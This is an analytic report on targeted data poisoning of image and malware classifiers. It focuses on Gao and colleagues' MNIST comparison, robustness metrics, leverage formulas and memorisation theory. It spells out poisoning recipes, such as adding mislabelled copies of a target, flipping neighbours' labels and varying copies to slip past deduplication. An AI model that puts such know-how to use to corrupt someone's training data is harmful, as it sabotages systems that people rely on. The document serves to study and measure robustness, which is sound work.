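# Clean accuracy and robustness to targeted data poisoning in standard classifiers

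## The attacker, the target and how robustness is measured

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters a few of the examples a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system gives a wrong answer on one particular input. This report covers attacks on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as scanned digits into 0 to 9 or computer files into harmless and malicious. A classifier learns from a training set of examples, each pairing an input with a label that names its class. A successful attack is hard to notice because the classifier still handles almost every other input as it would have without the attack.

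Attackers can reach training data because developers gather much of it from places they do not control. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), records a case in which people submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing and identifying malware, which caused that family to be misclassified.

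Developers mostly judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly after training on unaltered data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, compared several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and concluded that the more accurate methods might be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Testing that claim requires defining exactly what the attacker may do and how to measure the amount of poisoning a prediction withstands.

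### What the attacker may change

Take a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits and, outside it, an image of a 7 that the attacker wants the classifier to read as something else. That image, with its true label, is the target. The attacker knows the target before training starts and the developer does not. The budget, written b, is the number of training examples the attacker may change. Gao and colleagues distinguish the attacks by the kind of change:

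- Adding: the attacker inserts a copy of the target image with the label 1.
- Removing: the attacker deletes a training image of a 7 that closely resembles the target.
- Replacing: the attacker takes out that same 7 and puts a copy of the target, labelled 1, in its place.
- Flipping a label: the attacker leaves the picture of the 7 where it is and changes its label to 1.

A label flip is a special case of replacement, since it replaces an example with the same picture under a different label. A classifier that withstands every attack with b replacements therefore withstands every attack with b flips, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

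Researchers measure the budget in different units. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions and deletions, so replacing one image or flipping one label counts as two units. A guarantee against nine units covers nine inserted images but only four replaced ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, state the budget as a fraction of the training set, typically 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 1% is 500 images.

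Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights, and in Gao and colleagues' default setting the attacker knows even these. They also define a weaker attacker, who must choose the poison before the random choices are made. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, because a defender should measure the strongest threat. An attacker without that knowledge has to prepare the poison on a substitute network, and such attacks are much less effective.

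### Attacks that resemble targeted poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the classifier worse on all inputs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) gives the typical example of an attacker who controls 1% of the training data and tries to raise the test error by 10%. NIST points out that a developer who monitors overall accuracy will usually notice this kind of attack. By contrast, a targeted attack that causes one misclassification in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

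In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark called a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, to some training images and labels them all 1. The trained classifier then reads any digit with that square as a 1. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the input on which the trigger must appear. Terminology varies between papers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses "targeted" for backdoor poisoning, whereas *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) separates backdoors from "triggerless" attacks on individual inputs. From here on, "targeted poisoning" means only the triggerless kind.

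An attacker can also change the test input instead of the training data, adding faint noise to the 7 until a soundly trained classifier misclassifies it. This attack is usually called evasion, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the classifier through its training data and leaves the target unaltered.

Attacks also differ in how the altered examples may be labelled. In an arbitrary-label attack, the attacker may attach any label to any picture, as in the examples above. In a clean-label attack, every altered example must still look correctly labelled to a person. For example, the attacker might take training pictures of 1s, keep the label 1, and change the pixels by amounts too small to see, so that a network trained on them groups the target with the 1s. NIST describes a realistic case in which anyone can submit files to a malware-sharing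 platform but antivirus engines assign the labels. Most research on targeted poisoning has kept to clean labels because the attack is easy for someone who controls the labels, since a few copies of the target with the wrong label will teach the model the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues allowed arbitrary labels. Their setting also permits every clean-label attack, so a prediction is never harder to overturn there than under clean labels, and may be much easier.

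### Four ways from training data to a prediction

K-nearest neighbours (K-NN) stores the whole training set. To classify an image, it finds the K closest stored images, usually by straight-line distance between pixel values, and returns their most common label. Suppose K is 3 and the target's nearest neighbours are a 1 and two 7s, with a 7 the farthest. Inserting a copy of the target labelled 1, at distance zero, displaces that 7 and changes the vote to 1. The developer also has to choose K, often by cross-validation, which splits the training set into groups, predicts each group from the others, and keeps the K with the lowest average error. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, show that a poisoned example can therefore affect the prediction without being near the target. For example, it may shift the chosen K from 3 to 5 and so change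 the vote.

After training, logistic regression keeps only its weights and offsets, not the training examples. Each class c has a list w_c of weights, one per pixel, and an offset a_c. To score an image x for class c, the method multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and adds the offset, which gives w_c · x + a_c. It predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the joint probability of all the training labels as high as possible. Every example affects the same weights, so training on a 7 mislabelled as 1 raises the score for 1 on every image that shares its bright pixels, while training on correctly labelled 7s lowers it. The boundary between two classes is flat, so the method often cannot fit one odd example without misclassifying several ordinary ones.

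A multi-layer perceptron is a simple neural network with at least one layer between the pixels and the scores. Each unit in that layer computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer then applies logistic regression to the units' outputs instead of the pixels. Training computes how the error would change with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the function is nonlinear, the boundary between classes can curve, and with enough units it can curve around a single training example.

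A convolutional network is a neural network built for images. Its early layers slide small filters, grids of perhaps five by five weights, across the picture, and each filter responds to a pattern, such as a slanted stroke, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes, and a final layer turns the results into scores. Training works as it does for the perceptron but also adjusts the filters, so a poisoned example can change both the features the network uses to represent the target and the rule it applies to them. These networks usually reach higher clean accuracy on images than the other three methods.

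For K-NN with a fixed K, it is easy to identify which training examples determined a prediction. In the other three classifiers, a changed example affects weights that all the examples share, so the sure way to find its effect is to retrain.

### Robustness and accuracy under poisoning

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest number of training-data changes that makes the model misclassify the target. In symbols, let S be the training set, L the learning method, x the target input and y its true label. Then

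robustness(x, y) = the smallest b for which some training set S′, within b changes of S, gives L(S′)(x) ≠ y.

If the model already misclassifies an input, robustness on that input is 0, because the attacker doesn't have to do anything. Robustness is a property of a learning method, a training set and a type of attack taken together, rather than of one trained model, because, as Gao and colleagues stress, the learner returns a new model whenever the data change. Li and colleagues instead call a prediction robust if it stays the same, whether or not it is right. Their definition suits a user who does not know the true label, but it counts a wrong prediction that stays the same as robust, while the definition above scores it 0.

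Accuracy under poisoning at budget b is the share of test inputs still classified correctly when each is the target of a separate attack with that budget. An input counts as correct if its robustness is greater than b. At b = 0 the measure equals clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as b grows.

The attacker starts again from the clean training set for every target, so an accuracy under poisoning of 60% does not mean that one poisoned training set spoils 40% of the test inputs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an example with two test inputs and a budget large enough to overturn either prediction but not both at once. The accuracy is 0% if each input is attacked separately and 50% if the same poisoned training set is used for both.

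Gao and colleagues prove that average robustness equals the sum of accuracy under poisoning over the budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on. An input with robustness r withstands poisoning at budgets 0, 1, …, r − 1 and at no others, so it is counted r times in the sum. Dividing by the number of inputs gives the average.

If five test inputs, A to E, have robustness 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5, their average robustness is 10/5 = 2.

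| Budget b | Inputs still classified correctly | Accuracy under poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, C, D, E | 80% |
| 1 | C, D, E | 60% |
| 2 | E | 20% |
| 3 | E | 20% |
| 4 | E | 20% |
| 5 | none | 0% |

The last column adds up to 200%, or 2, as it should. Half of that total comes from E alone.

A second classifier might give all five inputs a robustness of 2. Its average robustness would also be 2, but its clean accuracy would be 100%, compared with 80% for the first. At a budget of 1, the second classifier still gets every input right, while the first drops to 60%. At a budget of 2, the second gets every input wrong, while the first still gets 20% right. The more accurate classifier is therefore less exposed to one change, more exposed to two, three or four, and equally robust on average. A claim that accurate models are more exposed is incomplete without a stated budget or a note that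 it refers to average robustness.

Many experiments report a third quantity, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues, for instance, train a network from eight random starts for each attack and count how often the attack produces the one label the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a 7 read as a 1 and the network reads it as a 4, they count the attack as a failure, although the network was not robust on that input by the definition above. Accuracy under poisoning can therefore be well below 30% when the attack success rate on the same inputs is 70%.

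### Bounds from attacks and from certificates

Computing robustness exactly requires considering every training set the attacker could produce. An attacker who can remove at most two examples from 60,000 can produce about 1.8 billion training sets, and a neural network would have to be retrained on each. Researchers therefore mostly compute bounds on robustness instead.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If inserting nine images makes the classifier misclassify the target, its robustness against insertions is at most nine, and a better attack might need only five. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a different attack might succeed. Accuracy measured under one attack is therefore always at least as high as the true accuracy under worst-case poisoning.

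A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Some certificates come from the way a classifier is built, as when the developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so that one inserted image can sway only one vote. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes another route and computes an interval that contains every set of weights the attacker could bring about, then looks for the worst prediction within it. If a certificate covers b changes and the prediction is correct, robustness is at least b + 1. (The formal definition in Gao and colleagues asks only for robustness of at least b, though their description in words matches the stricter reading, and figures from different papers can differ by one on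 this account.)

A prediction may still be safe beyond the budget that a certificate covers. Li and colleagues make this explicit with a tool for K-NN that returns one of three answers: certified, falsified or unknown. The tool takes a training set that may already contain up to n poisoned examples and tries to determine whether the prediction would have been the same without them. On CIFAR-10 with n = 150, it settled every test case, while two earlier methods, which could certify but never falsify, settled 36% and 10%. All three analysed K-NN, so the difference between 36% and 10% reflects the methods of proof, not the classifier. Even a bound that its inventors call tight may understate what a particular learning method can withstand. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which concerns models trained on random samples of the data and combined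 by vote, proves that nobody can certify a larger budget without assumptions about the underlying learning method.

Because of these gaps, comparing an attack on one classifier with a certificate for another can be misleading. Input E in the invented example has a robustness of 5, but suppose the only attack tried on it needs nine changes. Suppose also that a rival classifier has a true robustness of 7 on the same input, but its certificate covers just two changes and so proves only that its robustness is at least 3. Someone who compares the 9 with the 3 will prefer the wrong classifier. The opposite combination is safe. If a known attack overturns one classifier's prediction with four changes and a certificate shows that another withstands six of the same kind, the second is more robust on that input, and no later attack or proof can reverse the order.

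In the digit experiment, Gao and colleagues computed the robustness of K-NN exactly from the neighbours' votes. For logistic regression and the neural networks, they knew of no efficient attack that is provably the best, so they used a single heuristic attack. Their accuracy figures for those models are therefore upper bounds.

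## The MNIST comparison of four kinds of classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Gao and colleagues trained on all 60,000 of its training digits and measured the robustness of nearest neighbours on its 10,000 test digits. MNIST is the only dataset in their experiments, although their abstract refers to "real data sets". Earlier experiments on targeted poisoning had mostly tested only neural networks, whereas Gao and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier against the same attack.

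The comparison takes up about two pages at the end of a mostly mathematical paper on when learning remains possible under targeted poisoning. The abstract of Gao's later doctoral dissertation, *On Security and Privacy Implications of Modifying Machine Learning Datasets* (2022), summarizes the theorems but omits the comparison.

### Nearest neighbours and half the vote margin

For K-NN with a fixed K, a short formula gives the exact robustness of every prediction. Count the votes among the K nearest neighbours of the target. If the classifier is right, the margin m is the number of votes for the true label minus the number for the runner-up. If it is wrong, m is 0. Gao and colleagues prove that

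robustness to replacement = m/2, rounded up to a whole number.

The prediction depends only on the K nearest neighbours, and replacing one training image adds at most one image to them and removes at most one. The true label therefore loses at most one vote and a rival gains at most one, so the lead shrinks by at most two. Erasing a lead of m votes therefore takes at least m/2 replacements. An attacker can achieve this minimum by giving the runner-up's label to neighbours that carry the true label, since each such change cuts the lead by exactly two.

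This attack only changes labels, so against K-NN, an attacker who can only flip labels needs no more changes than one who can replace whole images.

If K = 5 and a target 7 has four 7s and one 1 as neighbours, the margin is 3. Half of that, rounded up, is 2.

| Replacements | Votes for 7 | Votes for 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The formula counts a tie as a successful attack. If the five neighbours are three 7s, a 1 and a 9, the margin is 2, and replacing a 7 with a 1 leaves two 7s, two 1s and a 9. Whether the classifier then errs depends on how it breaks ties. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) rank the labels in advance and give a tie to the higher-ranked one. The attacker therefore needs one more change whenever the margin is even and the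 true label ranks higher.

Adding images can be slightly harder than replacing them, because the attacker can't choose which neighbour to displace. Each added copy of the target, labelled 1, displaces the farthest of the five neighbours. If the two farthest are 7s, two copies displace them and the 1s win by three votes to two. If the farthest is the lone 1, the first copy only replaces it and the attacker needs three copies. In general, robustness to addition lies between m/2 and K/2, both rounded up. Gao and colleagues plot one curve for replacement and addition together.

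Removal is much harder. When the attacker deletes a 7 from the neighbourhood, the next nearest image takes its place, and for a well-written 7 that is usually another 7. Suppose the next two 1s are the 30th and 50th nearest images, and every other image from the 6th to the 50th is a 7. To give the 1s three votes out of five, the attacker has to delete all but two of the 47 nearer 7s. That takes 45 removals, whereas the same target needs only two replacements.

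### What happened as K grew

Gao and colleagues computed average robustness over the test digits for values of K up to 500. Robustness to replacement and addition grew almost linearly with K, and robustness to removal was far higher throughout.

The formula predicts linear growth if the true label keeps a steady share of the votes as the neighbourhood widens. If 90% of the neighbours are 7s and the other 10% are 1s, the lead is 80% of K and the robustness is 40% of K, which gives 4 at K = 10, 40 at K = 100 and 200 at K = 500. This growth could not continue indefinitely, because MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. A neighbourhood larger than that must include other digits, and at K = 60,000 every test image would have the same neighbours and get the same label.

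They also plotted accuracy under replacement for budgets of 0, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Clean accuracy fell slightly as K increased. With large K, around 80% of the test digits were still classified correctly at b = 100, when the attacker could replace one training image in 600.

At K = 500, a prediction survives 100 replacements only if its lead is more than 200 votes. If all the other neighbours vote for a single rival label, the true label needs at least 351 of the 500 votes. Accuracy of about 80% under 100 replacements means that roughly four in five test digits have a lead of that size. It also gives a lower bound on average robustness, which is the sum of accuracy under poisoning over all budgets. Each of the 101 budgets from 0 to 100 adds at least about 0.8, so average robustness is at least about 80 replacements.

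The formula also limits robustness, because a lead can't be larger than K and K/2 replacements can overturn even a unanimous vote. At budget b, accuracy under poisoning is zero for every K up to 2b. It reaches zero at b = 5 for K = 10, at b = 50 for K = 100, and at b = 100 for K = 200. (Under the tie rule that Jia and colleagues use, overturning a unanimous vote of 200 for a high-ranked label would take 101 replacements instead of 100.) The accuracy of around 80% at b = 100 must therefore come from values of K well above 200.

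### Adding copies of the target to the training set

The heuristic attack that Gao and colleagues used on logistic regression and the neural networks works as follows for each target and each budget b:

1. Train the classifier on the clean data and note which label gets the second-highest score on the target.
2. Add b copies of the target to the training set, all carrying that second-best label.
3. Train again and check whether the classifier still gets the target right.

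If the clean classifier classifies the target as a 7 and ranks 9 second, the attacker adds copies of it labelled 9. The second-ranked label is a natural choice because it starts closest to being predicted, though another label might need fewer copies.

Budgets ran up to 100 copies, or about 0.17% of the training set. Xu and colleagues typically allow 1%, which would be 600 images here. Repetition gives the copies more influence than that percentage suggests. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total error over all examples, so 100 identical images count as much as one image with 100 times the usual weight. Because the target is a test image, the training set contains no correctly labelled copy of it, and only the 7s that resemble it counteract the poisoned copies.

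The comparison covered logistic regression, a two-layer perceptron, a two-layer convolutional network, AlexNet, and K-NN with K = 200 and K = 500. AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012 with eight layers of weights. It was designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes and is very large for MNIST.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the perceptron, the convolutional network and AlexNet, which had low error on clean data, were less robust under poisoning. They attributed this to the low error that such models typically reach on their training data. They also concluded that K-NN with large K kept high accuracy under poisoning compared with the other models, with some loss of clean accuracy.

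The results appear as curves with no table of values, so the exact differences between the models are not available. The written conclusions also leave out logistic regression, which is a gap because it is the least flexible of the trained models and the natural one to compare with the networks.

Other experiments give a rough idea of the classifiers' clean accuracy. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017) reports 96.82% on MNIST for a perceptron with 64 units in its middle layer, trained without much tuning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports 90.05% for logistic regression, though with only 8,000 training images. The models in such a comparison may therefore differ by only a few percentage points before any attack.

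In the introduction, Gao and colleagues report observing that methods with high standard accuracy, such as convolutional networks, "are indeed more vulnerable" to targeted poisoning. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that "methods with high standard accuracy might be more vulnerable to instance-targeted poisoning attacks". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because results from a handful of classifiers on one dataset can suggest a general pattern but not establish it.

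### Dropout and L2 regularisation

Gao and colleagues also tested whether two common training techniques would protect the two-layer perceptron. Dropout sets a randomly chosen share p of the values entering a layer to zero at each training step, so the network can't learn to depend on any one of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Developers use both to stop a network from fitting accidental features of its training data.

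Gao and colleagues tried dropout with p = 0.5 and p = 0.2, and L2 regularisation with a penalty weight of 0.0005, against the same attack with added copies. The techniques raised clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack was lower than the plain perceptron's. The researchers concluded that these simple measures do not defend a network against targeted poisoning.

This test is small, but unlike the main comparison, it varies the network's clean accuracy while keeping its design the same. The more accurate versions are more vulnerable to poisoning, which fits the claim and can't be explained by a difference in the number of layers or units.

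This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that close fitting of the training data causes the vulnerability, since the penalty and dropout are both supposed to reduce it. They may have been too weak to counteract dozens of identical images. The test used only one penalty weight and two dropout rates, so it can't settle this. A much stronger penalty might have protected the target while lowering clean accuracy.

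### How much the design can support

The values for K-NN are exact, while those for the other models are upper bounds. K-NN is therefore more robust than a network at any budget where its value exceeds the network's upper bound.

The order of robustness among the trained models is much less certain. Even if logistic regression held up better than AlexNet against added copies, another attack might defeat it with fewer changes than it would take to defeat AlexNet. The claim that more accurate trained models are more vulnerable depends on this order.

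*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) proposes another way to search for an attack. The method estimates how far relabelling each training example would shift the model's predicted probability for the target, then uses these estimates to pick a set of examples whose relabelling should change the prediction. Applying it to the MNIST models would give a separate bound for label flips and might rank the models differently.

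Experiments with other attacks on MNIST show different robustness rankings. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), the attacker optimised ten poison images to raise the error of a classifier trained on 1,000 digits. The conclusion was that deep networks seemed "more resilient", at least in this simple case and with less than 1% of the data poisoned. Images optimised against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

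More recently, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compared logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (another method with flat boundaries) and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on MNIST, at 94.75%. It also held up best when 20% of the training labels were replaced at random with wrong ones, losing 0.75 percentage points of accuracy while logistic regression lost 7.05. But it was the easiest to backdoor, with a success rate of 100%, although the rates for the other two were above 98%. Neither attack is targeted poisoning in the sense used here, so these figures do not contradict Gao and colleagues. They do show that how robust the most accurate model is, compared with the others, can depend on the attack.

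The added images are identical to the target, so the attack succeeds exactly when the retrained classifier gives them their wrong label. Accuracy under this attack measures how well a model resists fitting one repeated, wrongly labelled image. A model that fits every training label perfectly will fail at b = 1, even if it classifies other images well. An attacker restricted to clean labels could not use these copies and would depend on how training on one image changes the prediction on another. The experiment doesn't measure this effect for the trained models.

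Exact copies are also easy to find, and a developer who deletes duplicates before training would reduce a budget of 100 to 1. The attacker could avoid this by varying the copies slightly. This would not weaken the attack on K-NN as long as the altered images stayed closer to the target than its real neighbours, but how much it would weaken the attack on the trained models is unknown.

K-NN's good results depend on K and b. Clean accuracy was highest at small K, where the classifier is also extremely fragile. With K = 1, a single well-placed image can change any prediction, and with K = 5, three such images are always enough. With K = 500, most predictions stay the same even with 100. K-NN thus had both the most fragile settings in the experiment and some of the most robust, though their clean accuracy differed only slightly.

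Within K-NN, accuracy and exposure do rise together as K shrinks, but the exposure comes from the arithmetic of voting and would exist even if a small K made the classifier less accurate. The ceiling also affects the comparison with the networks. At b = 100, K-NN with K = 200 gets every target wrong, so any network that still classifies a single target correctly does better. If the budgets had run to 250, K-NN with K = 500 would also have got every target wrong. Which method looks safer could therefore depend on whether the plot shows only the smaller budgets or extends beyond those tested.

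The hardest problem for the claim is that accuracy and capacity vary together. Capacity is how closely a model can fit whatever labels it receives, and the number of adjustable weights and offsets is a rough guide to it. On MNIST, logistic regression has 7,850, the perceptron with 64 middle units has 50,890, and the convolutional network in the 2017 back-gradient experiment had more than 450,000. Models with more capacity also tend to classify clean digits better, so a comparison across these designs can't show whether accuracy itself is linked to vulnerability to poisoning or whether capacity produces both. To separate them, an experimenter would need models with similar capacity and different accuracy, or the reverse. The dropout test, which used three variants of one small network, comes closest.

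Gao and colleagues lean towards model capacity as the explanation. They suggest that more complex models fit the training data better and are therefore easier to confuse at a chosen input. They offer "a possible interpretation", that "models that somehow 'memorize' their data could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning". Memorisation here has to mean more than storing the examples. K-NN stores every training image, as they point out, but with K = 500 it was among the hardest to poison because each stored image had only one vote in 500.

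## The view that accurate models are more exposed because they fit single examples

For one simple linear classifier, algebra gives the exact number of copies of the target an attacker must add. That number depends on how closely the classifier can fit a single example. Gao and colleagues suspected that this property made their networks easier to poison.

Suppose the classifier has to tell 7s from 1s, labelled +1 and −1 respectively. As in logistic regression, the score of an image x is a weighted sum of its pixels, f = w · x, and the classifier predicts 7 if the score is positive. Least-squares training picks the weights w that minimise the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a ten-digit version on MNIST that reached 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for logistic regression. The least-squares classifier is therefore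 a reasonable stand-in for the simplest trained model in the digit experiment.

### How many copies flip a prediction

The squared error is smallest where its slope is zero, and this condition gives an equation for the weights:

A w = s

Here A is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over all training images x_i, a square table with one row and one column for each pixel. The list s is the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. Adding b copies of the target x with the label y′ adds b x xᵀ to A and b y′ x to s. If w′ are the new weights and f′ = w′ · x is the target's new score, then

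A w′ + b f′ x = A w + b y′ x

Collecting terms and multiplying by the inverse of A gives

w′ − w = b (y′ − f′) A⁻¹x

Multiplying both sides by x turns the weights into scores:

f′ − f = bh (y′ − f′), where h = x · A⁻¹x

The number h is the leverage of x. It says how strongly a training example at x pulls the prediction there. Leverage is low when many training images resemble the target and high when the target has bright pixels that few of them share. Solving for f′ gives

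f′ = f + bh(y′ − f)/(1 + bh)

If the clean score is f = +1 and the copies carry the label y′ = −1, the new score is (1 − bh)/(1 + bh), which becomes negative once b exceeds 1/h.

The average leverage of the training images is easy to find. Their leverages add up to the number of features, because the sum of x_i · A⁻¹x_i is the trace of A⁻¹A, and that is the trace of an identity matrix with one row per feature. With 784 pixels and 60,000 images, the average is 784/60,000, or about 0.013. At that leverage, one copy lowers the score from 1 to 0.97, ten copies lower it to 0.77 and 50 copies to 0.21. The 77th copy makes it negative. An attacker with the 100 copies that Gao and colleagues allowed could therefore flip a typical prediction of this classifier. (In the ten-digit version, the attacker needs more than (f − g)/h copies, where g is the score of the rival digit, so a lead of 1 again takes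 77.)

For any positive score f, the attacker needs more than f/h copies. That number depends on how confidently the classifier scores this target and how much capacity it has per training example, and clean accuracy does not appear in the formula. Appending 784 columns of random noise to every image would double the average leverage and reduce the number of copies needed to about 39, without making the classifier more accurate. If the extra columns held useful features instead, accuracy and exposure would rise together. The calculation therefore supports the claim that accurate models are more exposed only where developers gain accuracy by adding capacity faster than data.

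In the extreme case, the model can fit every training label, including wrong ones. A linear classifier with more features than examples can usually do this, because the target has a component orthogonal to every training image. The leverage is then infinite, and a single copy moves the score all the way to y′. One copy is also enough against a nonlinear model that fits every label.

Granziol derives a similar formula for kernel ridge regression, which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks. This method scores an input by its similarity k to each of the n training examples, with a penalty λ that limits how closely it fits them. If the training set contains m mislabelled copies of one input, and the clean examples barely affect that input's score, the copies shift the score by y′ · mk/(nλ + mk). This is the least-squares result for a clean score of zero, with k/(nλ) as the leverage.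 When the penalty is weak, a few copies are enough to shift the score by nearly y′.

### Why accurate models tend to fit single examples

Neural networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels in a training set with random ones and trained several standard networks on it. The networks reached zero training error, although their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. Convolutional networks even fitted images made of random pixels. A network that can fit a whole training set of arbitrary labels can also fit one mislabelled copy of a target.

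Networks with this capacity can still classify new images well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit every training label. The bigger networks were therefore more accurate, and all of them were large enough to fit a poisoned label. Theorists use the term "benign overfitting" for models that fit wrong labels and still predict well on other inputs, though according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all of this theory for neural networks assumes data with far more dimensions than examples. The good predictions do not extend to the target of a copy attack, because the attacker has put that image into the training set.

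These results show that accuracy and memorisation are compatible. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that high accuracy can require memorisation. He measures how far a learner memorises a training example by taking the probability that the trained model predicts the example's label and subtracting the probability that it would do so if trained without that example. A difference near 1 means the model predicts the label only because the example was in the training data.

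In the simplest poisoning attack, the attacker adds one copy of the target with a wrong label. If the clean model never gives the target that label, the second probability in this definition is zero, and the copy's memorisation value equals the chance that the attack works.

Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, for example species seen from particular angles, and that a large share of images belong to rare ones. In a training set of n images, some subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all images, learning the label of its only example will improve predictions on future images from that subgroup. If the example is an outlier whose kind will hardly ever recur, learning its label is useless. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to do well on the first.

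He gives a numerical example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subgroups. Each one the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, not fitting these examples adds about 7 percentage points in total to an error of about 15% that no learner could avoid.

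A mislabelled copy of a rare target looks like one of these lone examples. A learner that ignored it would also have to ignore correctly labelled examples from rare subgroups, which would make it less accurate. This is the best argument for expecting accurate models to be exposed, because it applies to any learner, but it covers only rare targets. If an ordinary 7 is mislabelled, thousands of other 7s show the right label, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one is then unnecessary and can be harmful.

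Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it. They used this method because removing each example in turn and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

About 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but memorised examples include mislabelled and unrecognisable images, which one would expect to contribute less to accuracy than the average example.

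They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in its pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for almost all of the overall loss. An attacker who could only delete images would find some easy targets, because 774 of the test images each become noticeably more likely to be misclassified when one particular training image is removed.

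The MNIST row fits the memorisation view poorly. Feldman and Zhang included the dataset mainly for contrast, because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. If only 0.33% of its test images depend strongly on a memorised example, the need to memorise can't explain why the networks in the digit experiment were more accurate than simpler models. Those networks may have been able to memorise examples without needing to.

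Feldman showed that the average memorisation value over the training set equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. If two networks both fit every training label and have test accuracies of 95% and 99%, their average memorisation values are 0.05 and 0.01, so the more accurate network memorises less of its clean data. Yet adding a single mislabelled copy of the target to the training set makes both networks misclassify the target. The attack's success therefore depends on how easily a model would memorise poison, which is a different quantity from how much it has memorised.

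Training methods that restrict memorisation tend to reduce accuracy. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the trained model. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy that reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while the same networks trained without it reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training also adds random noise, so the loss of memorisation may not account for the whole difference. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

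### Capacity that accuracy does not need

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study models with more capacity than their task requires. They assume that the model class contains a classifier with no errors on clean data. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of additional sets of inputs that the model could label arbitrarily without losing any clean accuracy. They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if this number, counting only the sets that a permitted trigger can produce, is at least one and impossible if it is zero.

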